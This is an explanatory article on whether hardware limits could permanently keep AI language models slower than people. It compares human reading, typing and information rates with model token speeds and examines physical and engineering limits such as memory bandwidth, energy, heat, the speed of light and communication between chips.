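# Whether AI will always run slower than people: hardware limits on inference speed and the case against a permanent ceiling

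## What it means for an AI system to be slower than a person

The hardware-ceiling argument is the claim that limits of chips, memory or energy will permanently keep AI systems slower than people at some or all tasks. It mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which produce text one small piece at a time and must move a lot of data for each piece. Critics answer that today's speeds reflect the chips now on sale, their software and the price customers will pay for a quick answer. Few if any named authors defend the strongest form of the argument, in which AI will always be slower than people at everything. Weaker forms are easier to defend. Whether such a limit exists affects how much AI could speed up research and whether people can keep pace with the systems they supervise.

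An AI system can be faster than a person by one measure and slower by another, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different measures. Some count words per second, some count bits, and some time a whole job from start to finish.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the computer runs the input through all the layers of the model, which is called a forward pass. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass, so an answer of 300 words takes about 400 passes in a row. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that each pass uses the output of the one before, so no two passes within one request can run at the same time. Extra chips may make each pass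 shorter, but they cannot reduce the number of passes under this ordinary procedure.

This constraint does not apply to the user's prompt, because all of its tokens exist from the start and the system can process them together. Engineers therefore split the work into a "prefill" phase, which handles the prompt, and a "decode" phase, which generates the answer. Latency, the time between asking for a result and getting it, is measured separately for each phase. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) gives the standard names: time to first token for prefill and time between tokens for decode. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in a single stream of output, which equals one second divided by the time between tokens. For example, a gap of 20 milliseconds means 50 tokens a second.

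Moving data takes up most of that gap. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, sit in memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data between the two. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an imbalance between prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it loads for many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, it loads the same weights to produce a single token, and its arithmetic units sit idle while the next data arrive.

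The weights are only part of the load. To avoid recomputing its work on earlier text, the system stores intermediate results for every token so far, in what engineers call the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it holds). *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

$$M_{KV} = 2\,L\,\ell\,d\,\frac{h_{kv}}{h}\,b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the text in tokens, $d$ the width of the model, $h_{kv}/h$ the share of its "attention heads" that keep their own keys and values, and $b$ the number of bytes per stored number. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, this comes to about 4 gigabytes for one request of 32,000 tokens. Longer texts can reverse the proportions. In an example from *PackKV* (2025), a model with 14 gigabytes of weights needs 50 gigabytes of cache at 100,000 tokens, and the chip has to read all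 of both for each new token. So a model tends to slow down as its text grows.

Companies that run these models usually group requests into a batch and process it in one forward pass, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for every user. This raises throughput, the total work the system does per second. If a server handles 100 requests at 50 tokens a second each, its throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but its serial speed is still 50. Memory limits the size of the batch because each request needs its own cache. When comparing AI with people, high throughput therefore doesn't imply a short wait for a single user.

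### Reading, typing and thinking rates

Multiplying words a minute by four thirds and dividing by sixty gives tokens a second. Typing is the slowest of the human rates. In a Finnish analysis of 136 million keystrokes, described in The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, and a small fraction managed 120 or more. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read Short Texts* reports that participants read silently at 252 words a minute, read aloud at 160, and talked about their routines and their experience of COVID-19 at 176 to 180. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of research on language and the mind, gives 238 words a minute for silent reading of non-fiction.

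Those reading figures agree because the methods were similar. Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate*, note that estimates in the literature run from 100 to 1,500 words a minute. In their own experiments, they flashed words one after another on a screen. The rate approached 1,200 words a minute when they isolated word decoding from other demands, and fell to 800 when there were more words than short-term memory could hold. A figure for human reading speed is therefore imprecise unless it specifies how much the reader has to retain.

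Thinking speed is even harder to express in words per minute. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who in 2023 forecast the speed of language models in 2030, uses 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. He took the figure from a study of inner speech by Korba, partly because it is close to common figures for reading and listening. But people seem to think in fragments, and Korba's study also estimates that the same thoughts written out as full sentences would run at about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. A model that generates 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast as a person by the first measure and about half as fast by the second.

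| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 |
| Typing, very fast | 120 | 2.7 |
| Reading aloud | 160 | 3.6 |
| Talking | 176–180 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Silent reading | 238–252 | 5.3–5.6 |
| Thinking, clipped inner speech | 380 | 8.4 |
| Recognising flashed words | up to about 1,200 | 27 |
| Thinking, written out in full | about 4,200 | 93 |

Even if we knew exactly how fast people think, comparing that speed with a model's would be difficult. Language models tend to be wordy when they reason, so one word of a model's reasoning may contribute less than one word of a person's. But a model's output is often finished text or code, and people take far longer to write a word than to think one.

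### Ten bits a second

Human speed can also be measured in bits rather than words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. As Neith recounts in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, the two neuroscientists gathered existing records of timed performances from published studies, popular articles and Guinness World Records, and converted each into bits.

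The conversion starts from the range of things a person might do in the next second. Zheng and Meister define the rate as

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the person's actions, meaning an observer's uncertainty about which action will come, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. The task decides which differences count. Pressing another key is a different action for a typist, while pressing the same key slightly harder is noise. If the performance has no errors, the second term is zero and the calculation becomes short. A very good typist copying a manuscript produces two words a second, a word has about five characters, and English carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable:

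$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that people take information in at about the same rate as they put it out, which suggests that slow fingers are not what holds the typist back. The best evidence is a sport in which competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, which separates looking from moving. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so a record-holder who inspected it for 5.5 seconds absorbed 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros is 5 bits a second.

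The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. In Zheng and Meister's own table, reading comes to 28–45 bits a second, speech to 39 and recognising line drawings to 30–50. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant company Paradromics, takes the same evidence to show a bottleneck below 50. Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are accurate to within a factor of two; Xie and Alanwar, who collect a wider set, allow about an order of magnitude. This uncertainty doesn't affect Zheng and Meister's main point that the senses take in roughly a hundred million times more information than behaviour uses. It matters more when comparing the speeds of a person and a machine, because a factor of five can change which is faster.

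Part of the spread comes from the method. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains that a bit rate for speech depends on the units chosen and the statistical model used to predict them. A model that uses more context can encode the same speech in fewer bits. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second based on its sounds and about 13 based on its words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in language.

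Other critics say the measure leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks but told The New York Times that the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Meister accepts that the study covers mostly conscious processing and, in Neith's account, says nobody has yet produced a counterexample from unconscious processing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reads the number as the rate at which people update high-level choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next. The body and the lower nervous system then carry out each choice with fast, precise movements that the measure does not count separately. Jiang leaves open whether a faster inner stream of plans lies behind the behaviour. The economist Colin Camerer suspects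 that the experiments are too simple to show what the brain can do.

If we count bits as we do for a typist, a token carries nearly 4 bits, so a model that generates 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second, some nineteen times the human figure. But bits don't measure the difficulty of a task, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the model is slower than a person. A chess player who picks one of thirty-two legal moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes two seconds or twenty minutes. The measure suits copying, reading and reacting, but it is much less useful for proofs or programs, where a short answer may take a lot of work. Zheng and Meister don't use it to argue for a ceiling on machines. They expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, because computing power doubles every two years, and they imagine future roads built for machines that process kilobits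 a second.

### Completion time

For most purposes the useful quantity is completion time, the clock time from the start of a task to an acceptable result. For a language model it has four parts:

$$T = t_{\text{first}} + \frac{N}{s} + t_{\text{tools}} + t_{\text{retries}}$$

The first term is the time to first token. $N$ is the number of tokens the model needs, including any reasoning before its answer, and $s$ is its serial speed. The third term covers tool use and waiting, for instance while a program runs or a web page loads, and the last covers attempts that fail and have to be restarted.

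In an invented example, a person finishes a task in 10 minutes and a model needs 40,000 tokens to finish it, with the other terms close to zero. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and is slower than the person. At 800 tokens a second, it takes 50 seconds and is much faster. The model matches the person's time at 40,000 tokens divided by 600 seconds, or about 67 tokens a second.

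In the slow case the model finishes after the person, even though it writes 44 times as fast as an average typist. In 10 minutes that typist could produce at most about 510 words, or 680 tokens, while the model needs almost sixty times as many tokens to reach its answer. Comparing only tokens per second with words per minute therefore gives the wrong result for this task. The model's time can be shortened by a faster chip, which raises $s$, or by a model that reaches the answer with less text, which lowers $N$. Halving $N$ saves exactly as much time as doubling $s$.

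The other terms also affect completion time. If the task includes five minutes of waiting for a program to run, the total at 800 tokens a second becomes 350 seconds, and doubling the serial speed to 1,600 saves only 25 of them. If instead half of all attempts fail, the model needs two on average. At 100 tokens a second, a single attempt takes under seven minutes and beats the person, but two in succession take more than thirteen and do not. Running several attempts side by side would use throughput to avoid that delay, provided someone pays for the extra computing and can tell which attempt succeeded.

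### Why the comparison needs equal quality

A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers before a language model has finished writing out the answer, but its speed at this narrow task doesn't show that it thinks faster, and it cannot draft a contract at all. For the same reason, tokens per second alone cannot show that a language model is faster than a person. Systems that handle a wider range of harder tasks generally need more computation per step or more steps, so raw speed tends to fall as ability rises.

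A fair comparison therefore requires fixing the task and the standard of acceptance before timing either side. A model that returns a wrong proof in nine seconds is not faster than a mathematician who needs a week to produce a correct one. Similarly, if a model spends fifteen minutes on a report that a person could not have matched in a day, the person's hasty ten-minute version does not show that the model is slower. If one side cannot meet the standard in any amount of time, the difference is one of ability rather than speed.

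One can still compare speed in general by timing people and models on a class of tasks that both can complete, preferably the harder ones. The result depends heavily on which class is chosen. As models become more capable, the hardest shared tasks also become longer and may call for many more tokens. Models could therefore get faster at every fixed task from one year to the next while their lead or lag on the hardest shared tasks barely changed.

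### Versions of the claim, and what "permanently" requires

The claim that AI is slower than people can be weaker or stronger in at least four respects, and in each the weaker version is much easier to support.

| | Weak reading | Strong reading | What would refute the strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Slower at some tasks | Slower at every task | One task that an AI system finishes first |
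| Quality | Slower to reach a result as good as a person's | Slower to reach any result | One quick result, even a poor one |
| Cost | Slower for the same money | Slower whatever anyone pays | One quicker system, however expensive |
| Time | Slower now | Slower for ever | One quicker system at any later date |

These readings can be combined, and an argument can shift from one to another unnoticed. If a company sells the 50-token service from the example at an ordinary price and the 800-token service at a very high one, the same model is slower than the person at equal cost but faster when cost is no limit. The measured speed of a standard chatbot is evidence of what customers get now at current prices. It supports a claim about all future systems only if there is a further argument that none can be faster. The reading most worth testing is an intermediate one, that AI will stay slower at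 some tasks people care about, at equal quality, however much anyone spends.

"Permanently" sets a high bar. For a given task and standard of quality, the ceiling holds only if

$$\min_{h,\,a,\,b}\; T_{\text{AI}}(h, a, b) \;>\; T_{\text{person}}$$

where the minimum runs over all hardware $h$ that physics allows, all algorithms $a$ and all budgets $b$. Showing that one kind of chip cannot move data fast enough does not establish this, because another kind of memory might, or many chips might share the load. Nor does a limit on the time per forward pass, if some algorithm gets more than one token from each pass or needs fewer tokens. High prices do not count either, since a budget can grow.

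A permanent ceiling would require a limit that applies to AI systems but not to people. Some delays will remain however much hardware, algorithms and budgets improve, but they affect people too. If a bacterial culture takes three days to grow, an AI system and a human biologist both have to wait three days. Such a delay limits how far ahead of the biologist the AI system can get, but does not put it behind.

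## What physics allows: chips compared with brains

The basic speeds of brains and chips favour chips. Neurons fire roughly 1 to 100 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second. The comparison matters because neither money nor better engineering could remove a limit set by a law of nature.

### The clock-speed argument

Some people divide one rate by the other and conclude that AI will think millions of times faster than people. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) briefly criticizes this reasoning. In the comments, Erdil names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as someone who has used it. According to Erdil, Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson in a 2010 debate that clock speed was a big reason processors could beat brains, and that the only barrier was that processors did not yet run the brain's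 algorithm.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that a fast serial processor can imitate many slow units by working through them in turn, but adding more slow units doesn't speed up a calculation whose steps must happen in order. He concludes that someone who can run a billion operations in sequence each second, instead of 100, should need fewer operations in total to build general intelligence. Cannell, an engineer, replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it takes one step at a time, so efficient computing has to be parallel.

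Erdil objects that a chip can't do a useful unit of thinking in one clock tick. On the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a forward pass, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks. A language model runs about 200 of these in sequence for each token, which gives Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds per token. In the comments, Erdil still expects that AI can come to think faster than people, but because of throughput and better software rather than the ratio of clock ticks to neuron firings.

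The same objection applies to neurons, as a commenter points out, because a single firing does no useful thinking either. It is better to compare how many steps can happen in a row. Suppose a person reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds, and the signal to the limb takes 100 of them. The remaining 200 milliseconds allow 200 neural steps in a row at 1,000 firings a second, which is about the fastest a neuron can fire, or 20 steps at 100 firings a second. A chip completes 200 million clock cycles in the same time, or at least a million for each neural step.

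Current chips waste most of those ticks, but no law of physics requires them to. A commenter notes that multiplying two matrices of width $N$ needs only about $\log N$ operations in a row, because a machine with enough arithmetic units can compute all the products at once and then add them in pairs. For a width of 10,000 that is about 15 operations, so 200 multiplications in a row need about 3,000. At ten ticks per operation, the whole sequence would take 30 microseconds on a one-gigahertz chip. This estimate leaves out the time to move data, which is the hard part, but it shows that the 20 milliseconds come from the way chips work now.

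### The reply from power density

Another commenter defends the clock-speed comparison as a stand-in for power. A desktop processor dissipates about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the silicon is a millimetre thick. A brain spreads 10 to 20 watts over more than a litre, which is roughly 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The processor's power density is therefore about 100,000 times higher. Below about 5 gigahertz, engineers can usually get a faster clock by using more power, so a computation that fits in a brain should be able to run much faster in silicon.

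The factor of 100,000 exaggerates the room for improvement. It is based on the volume of the silicon without its cooling equipment, while the brain's volume includes its blood vessels. If a 700-watt chip and its cooling fill a litre, the density is 0.7 watts per cubic centimetre, only about 70 times the commenter's figure for the brain. Power density also measures energy use, not how much thinking a device gets from each joule. If silicon needed a thousand times the brain's energy for the same work, the first thousandfold increase in power would only let it work as fast as the brain.

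Cannell's longer essay, *Brain Efficiency*, gives an example of how large that penalty can be. Suppose a graphics chip simulated a brain-sized network and fetched every connection weight from memory 3 centimetres away. Each cycle would use about 3 kilojoules, so 100 cycles a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because its synapses store the weights where they use them. For a machine built the same way, Cannell estimates 10 watts at the brain's top rate of a kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. Ten kilowatts is about what one rack in a data centre draws, so on these figures a brain-like machine a thousand times faster than a brain would be affordable to run, but nobody yet knows how to build one.

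Nobody does yet, and the reply also assumes that silicon can carry out the brain's computation. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models argues in the comments under Erdil's post that a digital machine of finite precision can reproduce what neurons do, because neurons are noisy and so have finite precision themselves. This is plausible, but it relies on a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. It is less certain how many operations a real neuron needs. Erdil uses an estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second for the whole brain (a FLOP is one addition or multiplication), about the same as Nvidia's H100 chip. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objects that a chip's FLOP rate counts the results it delivers, while the brain's figure describes internal activity. Measured by results delivered, a person asked to multiply decimals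 manages fewer than 0.008 a second.

This uncertainty weakens any precise estimate of the speed-up, but it gives little support to the argument for a hardware ceiling. To be faster than a person, an AI system only has to reach results of the same quality in less time, whether or not it copies the brain's computation.

### Energy and heat

The best-known floor on the energy of computing is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

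$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the cost of switching a logic gate in a modern chip between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the floor. They expect conventional transistors to stay well above it, because storing a bit reliably takes another factor of ten to a hundred. Wires add more. In their figures, a 16-bit operation costs about 0.15 picojoules, while reading a single bit from memory costs about 5, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once.

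Ho and colleagues add up the energy used by transistors and wires and estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of about five. Their estimate excludes reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits and can recover much of the energy they use. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computing is the only way around Landauer's limit, and classical physics sets no known minimum on its energy use. But reversible circuits save energy partly by running slowly, so they look more useful for low-energy throughput than for serial speed.

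Landauer's limit restricts the energy per operation rather than the number of operations per second. Erdil estimates that one forward pass of a large language model takes $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ FLOP. At the H100's efficiency of about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule, the larger figure uses 0.7 joules, so the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens a second takes 700 watts, the rated power of a single H100. That token rate is about 120 times the rate of clipped inner speech. With the 200-fold improvement in efficiency, the same arithmetic would take 3.5 watts. Memory traffic would add to both totals, perhaps a great deal, but the energy needed for arithmetic does not keep a model slower than a person.

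Removing the heat is harder than supplying the power. Cannell calculates that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width, but giving off the same heat, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, and that a brain-sized machine running at gigahertz speeds would be hotter than the surface of the sun. These figures assume that the machine loses heat only by radiation. On that assumption an H100, which gives off 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, would reach nearly 2,000 kelvin. Processors actually run below 373 kelvin because air or liquid carries the heat away. Cooling still forces designers to keep chips thin and spread them out, which lengthens the distances between them.

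### Size and the speed of light

Signals travel much faster in a machine than in a brain. The fastest axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at about 100 metres a second, while signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light. In the millisecond a signal takes to cross 10 centimetres of brain along an axon, a signal in a wire could cross a machine 150 kilometres wide. Light in a hollow-core optical fibre travels about twice as fast as a signal in a wire. Brains have little room to speed up, since human axons may already be at or close to their physical limit, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*.

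The speed of light does limit clock speed. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one H100 clock cycle, so a large machine cannot keep all its parts in step at that rate. In a discussion of this limit in the comments under Erdil's post, the chip engineer proposed giving every weight in a model its own multiplying unit, so that the machine would never wait for weights to arrive. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. The engineer estimated that such hardware could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

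Erdil replied that a single die, or piece of silicon, with $10^{15}$ units would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light needs more than 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so one clock for the whole die could run at no more than about 300 kilohertz. Erdil thought even this was optimistic, because signals might have to cross more than once per tick and each layer of the model can start only after the one before it finishes. But such a slow clock might produce so little heat that builders could stack the silicon and shorten the distances.

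The engineer answered that nobody would use one die with one clock. The machine would have about 10,000 dies joined by optical links, with a cluster of dies for each layer and a fast clock on every die. It would also be pipelined, so each cluster would start on the next input as soon as it had passed on its last result. Erdil objected that the delay per token would suffer in much the same way. Erdil is right about pipelining, which raises throughput by keeping every die busy but does not reduce the delay for a single stream of text.

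Dividing the machine by layer does shorten the distance a signal travels, however. If 200 layers share 2 square kilometres, each fills a square 100 metres across, and a signal travels roughly 100 metres per layer instead of a kilometre. At the speed of light, the travel time for a forward pass would be about 70 microseconds, compared with about 670 for the single die with one crossing per layer. The single die would therefore produce 1,500 tokens a second, or 150 if every layer needed ten crossings, which is still about 18 times the rate of inner speech. These machines would need the silicon of nearly two billion H100s, so they are not practical. The engineer expects companies to prefer slower systems that share their hardware, because those systems earn more from the same silicon and power.

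### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

If brains were already close to the best that physics allows, machines would have less room to improve on them. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, mainly because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each firing. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for its size. This argument depends heavily on the energy needed to send bits along wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes a minimum amount of energy. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use.

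Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, rejects the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argues that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since the Earth carries a great deal of stored data around the sun using almost no energy. Chips lose energy in their wires because ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about a million times more energy in their wires than necessary. Byrnes describes possible remedies, such as tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but thinks they would be very hard to manufacture at scale.

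Another critic checked Cannell's figure against a commercial coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal sent through 100 metres of the cable loses 906 milliwatts as heat, and the remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss works out to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 175 times below Cannell's lower figure. The calculation appears in the *Award Ceremony* post, which reports the result of a prize contest on Cannell's claims. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, but he became much more sceptical after the contest and judged the tile model probably invalid.

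In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil also disputes the estimate for synapses. Cannell assumes that an 8-bit multiplication must use a noisy analogue signal, which takes about 6,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles). The thermodynamic minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell replied that the claim covers only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed to say so more carefully. Cannell thereby concedes that the limit comes from a type of machine and not from thermodynamics. Outside the forum, the physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). David Wolpert expects the same of signals along an axon, in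 Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020).

The critics seem right about the fundamental limits, but Cannell has a point about present technology. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that brains still use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems for learning over a lifetime. The dispute matters less for speed, because even if Cannell is right, a faster machine is possible with proportionately more power. Cannell doesn't argue for a ceiling on speed, and describes the brain as a million times slower than digital computers. On this view, neurons evolved to be slow because a huge slow memory is more useful than a small fast one for the same energy.

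No known law of physics keeps machines below human speed. The brain thinks at human speed on 20 watts, so a permanent ceiling would require some reason why chips can never do what cells do. But physics does not guarantee fast AI either. Cannell estimates that one graphics chip from 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at brain speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand such chips could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at once, but this would not make any single copy faster. The speed of a single copy depends on how quickly the chips can read their memory and exchange results.

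## Calculated speed limits for language models

Four calculations published between 2022 and 2025 put the top serial speed of a large language model at from 50 to about 1,400 tokens a second. They cover similar chips and use much the same arithmetic. Most of the difference between their results comes from delays that don't shrink with the amount of work, such as the time a chip needs to start a multiplication or to exchange results with other chips.

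### The limit for a single chip

Suppose one chip serves one user. It has to read every weight for each token, so its serial speed can't exceed

$$s_{\max} = \frac{M}{S}$$

where $M$ is the memory bandwidth and $S$ the size of the weights in bytes. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip, which reads 8 terabytes a second, needs 17.5 milliseconds to go through them, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second. That is about seven times the rate of clipped inner speech, but below the estimate of 93 tokens a second for thoughts written out in full.

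*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that adding arithmetic units would not raise this limit. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would raise it fourfold, about as much as Nvidia's memory bandwidth grew over the two chip generations from the A100 to the B200. The same formula works for phones. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second can't run a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights faster than about 19 tokens a second, which is close to what current phones achieve.

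### Splitting the work over many chips

Several chips can each hold part of a model and read their parts at the same time. In 2022 the forecaster Jacob Steinhardt calculated how fast a model could run this way. He wanted to know how quickly future AI systems could do research, which depends on both the time one forward pass takes and the number of passes a data centre can run at once.

Steinhardt starts with a toy model that multiplies by 16 square matrices in a row, each 4,096 numbers wide, on a single A100. For one request, the chip spends about 330 microseconds reading the matrices and only 1.6 microseconds on arithmetic. Its utilisation, the share of its peak arithmetic speed that it uses, is about 0.5%. With a batch of 256 requests, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic 400, so the chip does 256 times the work in almost the same time. Each matrix takes about 25 microseconds at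 this batch size. If four chips each hold a quarter of every matrix, the time per matrix falls to about 6 microseconds.

More generally, each chip holds a square block of the matrix, $m$ numbers wide, and multiplies it by a batch of $b$ inputs. If the network is fast enough to ignore, the time for one multiplication is

$$t = \max\left(\frac{4mb + 2m^2}{M},\; \frac{2m^2 b}{C}\right)$$

where $C$ is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP a second. The first term is the time to read and write memory at 2 bytes per number, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Smaller blocks finish sooner, but below a certain size the arithmetic units have to wait for memory. The smallest block that keeps them busy has $m = b = 3C/M$, which gives

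$$t = \frac{54\,C^2}{M^3}$$

For an A100, with 312 trillion FLOP a second and a bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, this comes to about 0.7 microseconds, or about 1.2 for a realistic network. Steinhardt then allows for a utilisation of 30–50% and about 1.5 microseconds of fixed latency, which gives 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind released in 2022, has 160 multiplications in a row, so a forward pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which is roughly 1,400 tokens a second. Steinhardt compares the time per forward pass with the 250 milliseconds a person takes to read one word.

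The model's width doesn't appear in the formula, because a wider model needs more chips rather than more time. For models of that period, the scheme requires roughly 500 to 2,000 chips.

Steinhardt also found that a company could run a model faster by using its chips less efficiently. If it makes both the blocks and the batches $k$ times smaller, each chip has $k^3$ times less work. Utilisation falls to $1/k$, so the multiplication finishes $k^2$ times sooner. Halving the utilisation therefore makes the model four times as fast but doubles the chip time needed per token. If this continued indefinitely, hardware would set no limit on speed, but the cost per token would keep rising.

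The speedup from adding chips stops quite early, because the fixed latency stays the same however small the blocks become. At 1.5 microseconds for each of Chinchilla's 160 multiplications, a forward pass takes at least 0.24 milliseconds, which limits speed to about 4,200 tokens a second. The $k^2$ rule can therefore raise the speed in Steinhardt's practical estimate about threefold, after which extra chips don't help. Steinhardt knew that latency would eventually limit speed but left it out of the formula.

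### Why another estimate came to 20 milliseconds

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimates 20 milliseconds per token, nearly thirty times slower than Steinhardt's estimate for the same chip.

The two estimates differ in how much overhead they allow for each multiplication. In Steinhardt's formula, a chip works on its block at full capacity for 0.7 microseconds. With Erdil's measured minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same block would use about 15% of the chip's capacity. Erdil therefore allows 100 microseconds for each multiplication, long enough that the overhead hardly matters.

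A pass that makes good use of the chips takes 20 milliseconds, but a pass can be faster. If a company accepts poor utilisation and splits each multiplication until only the overhead is left, the 200 multiplications in a pass take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. This estimate is close to Steinhardt's figure but leaves out the time the chips need to exchange results.

Erdil offered the estimate partly to explain why companies were not serving models much faster in 2024. Good utilisation is a sensible assumption for that purpose but a poor one for a permanent ceiling, which has to hold however much anyone spends.

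### The delay from exchanging results

When several chips share a multiplication, each ends up with only part of the sum. The chips have to add these parts together, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the next step can begin. The time the all-reduce takes is the synchronisation delay.

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes this delay in a fuller calculation. The paper divides the time for a forward pass into arithmetic, reading memory, sending data between chips, and a fixed latency for starting each operation, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, one common all-reduce method takes at least 30 microseconds on a machine with eight H100 chips, even if the chips exchange a single byte. Network capacity becomes the main limit only when the chips exchange more than about 10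 megabytes at once, which would take a batch of 500 or more requests per chip.

A simplified version of Erdil's calculation shows how these delays limit speed:

$$t = 2\,L\,r\,h\,(\sqrt{n} - 1) + \frac{pN}{nM}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $r$ the number of all-reduces per layer (usually four), $h$ the time for a message to pass from one chip to the next (about 1 microsecond), $n$ the number of chips, $N$ the number of weights and $p$ the number of bytes per weight. The first term is the synchronisation delay, which grows with $n$ because the messages in each all-reduce travel twice round a group of about $\sqrt{n}$ chips. The second term is the time to read the weights, which falls as more chips share them.

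For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, the formula gives these times on H100 chips:

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if its memory were large enough) | 42 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

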